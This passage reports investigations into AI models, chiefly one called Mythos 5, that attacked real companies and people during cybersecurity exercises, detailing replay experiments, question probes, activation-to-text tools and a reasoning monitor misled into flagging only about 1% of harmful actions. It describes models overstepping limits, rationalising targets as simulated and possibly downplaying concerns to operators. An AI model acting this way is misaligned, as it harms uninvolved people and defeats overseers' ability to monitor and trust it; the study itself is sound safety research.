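The same kind of experiment led to a different conclusion about Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The model said openly that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise included it. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. When the investigators added a notice from the company's system saying that access was forbidden, the share of runs in which the model interacted with the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought it had permission, which it had hardly checked.

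An internal research model once stopped on its own when it recognised the name of a real company. This is weak evidence of caution, because when investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another test, they gave it an official way to abandon the task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was no longer available. This suggests that the model was not particularly inclined to attack other systems and continued partly because it had no clear way to stop.

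As in the tests of simpler agents, the investigators created situations where the possible motives would lead to different actions. They needed a good list of explanations, a complete record of what had happened, and the ability to rerun the same model with one detail changed, but they didn't need to be better at hacking than the models.

### Evidence from questions and internal activity

The investigators also cut the record off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share later fell almost to zero and was still that low when the model published the software. But the wording of the question affected the answers, so they are uncertain evidence of what the model believed.

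Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide their actions. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators said that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Although the difference was small, Anthropic thinks the model may play down its concerns to people. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

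A program that translates the model's internal activity into words provided another hint. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation before 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these cases the program's description suggested that the environment was real. But such programs can produce false descriptions, and their descriptions can be ambiguous. Sometimes the program described the model as building a justification for continuing, which might mean that it was rationalising or only that it was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic therefore treats this evidence as weak.

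A model's reasoning could mislead an observer even if the model didn't intend it to. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, with the internal research model, the monitor detected the problem only when the model stated it.

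### Other readings of the incidents

Anthropic considered several explanations that would make the models' motives less concerning. Much of their training takes place in simulated environments, so they may have learned to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Models also tend to continue what they are already doing. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of the exercise, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The replays also started partway through the record, so some of the bad behaviour may have carried over from the earlier part.

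The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected to an exercise. In this case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add more and more evidence that its target was a real person. After about four edits on average, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

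These results support the view that the model's behaviour didn't follow from its stated beliefs. They seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5, but the two groups studied different incidents and put the evidence in different places. Anthropic added its warning to the result of the model's latest action, while the institute edited a summary of earlier work. The reminder experiment suggests that a warning may have much less effect if the model read it earlier.

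Järviniemi and colleagues also compared the reasons models gave when asked whether the target was real. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. One was that the target must be an AI agent because the project's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random errors would probably have supported both conclusions, so the pattern is evidence of bias. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than any other model they tested.

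Better behaviour by newer models is difficult to interpret. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the institute's replays, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. Anthropic had the opposite difficulty, interpreting harmful behaviour, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In its simulations, they took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, but only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

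Both investigations are limited as evidence of motive because they relied heavily on language models to classify the results and because Anthropic was assessing its own products. The company has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the records for a separate investigation.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of a problem this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so the auditors had never seen Mythos 5 choose between giving up and attacking something that might be real.
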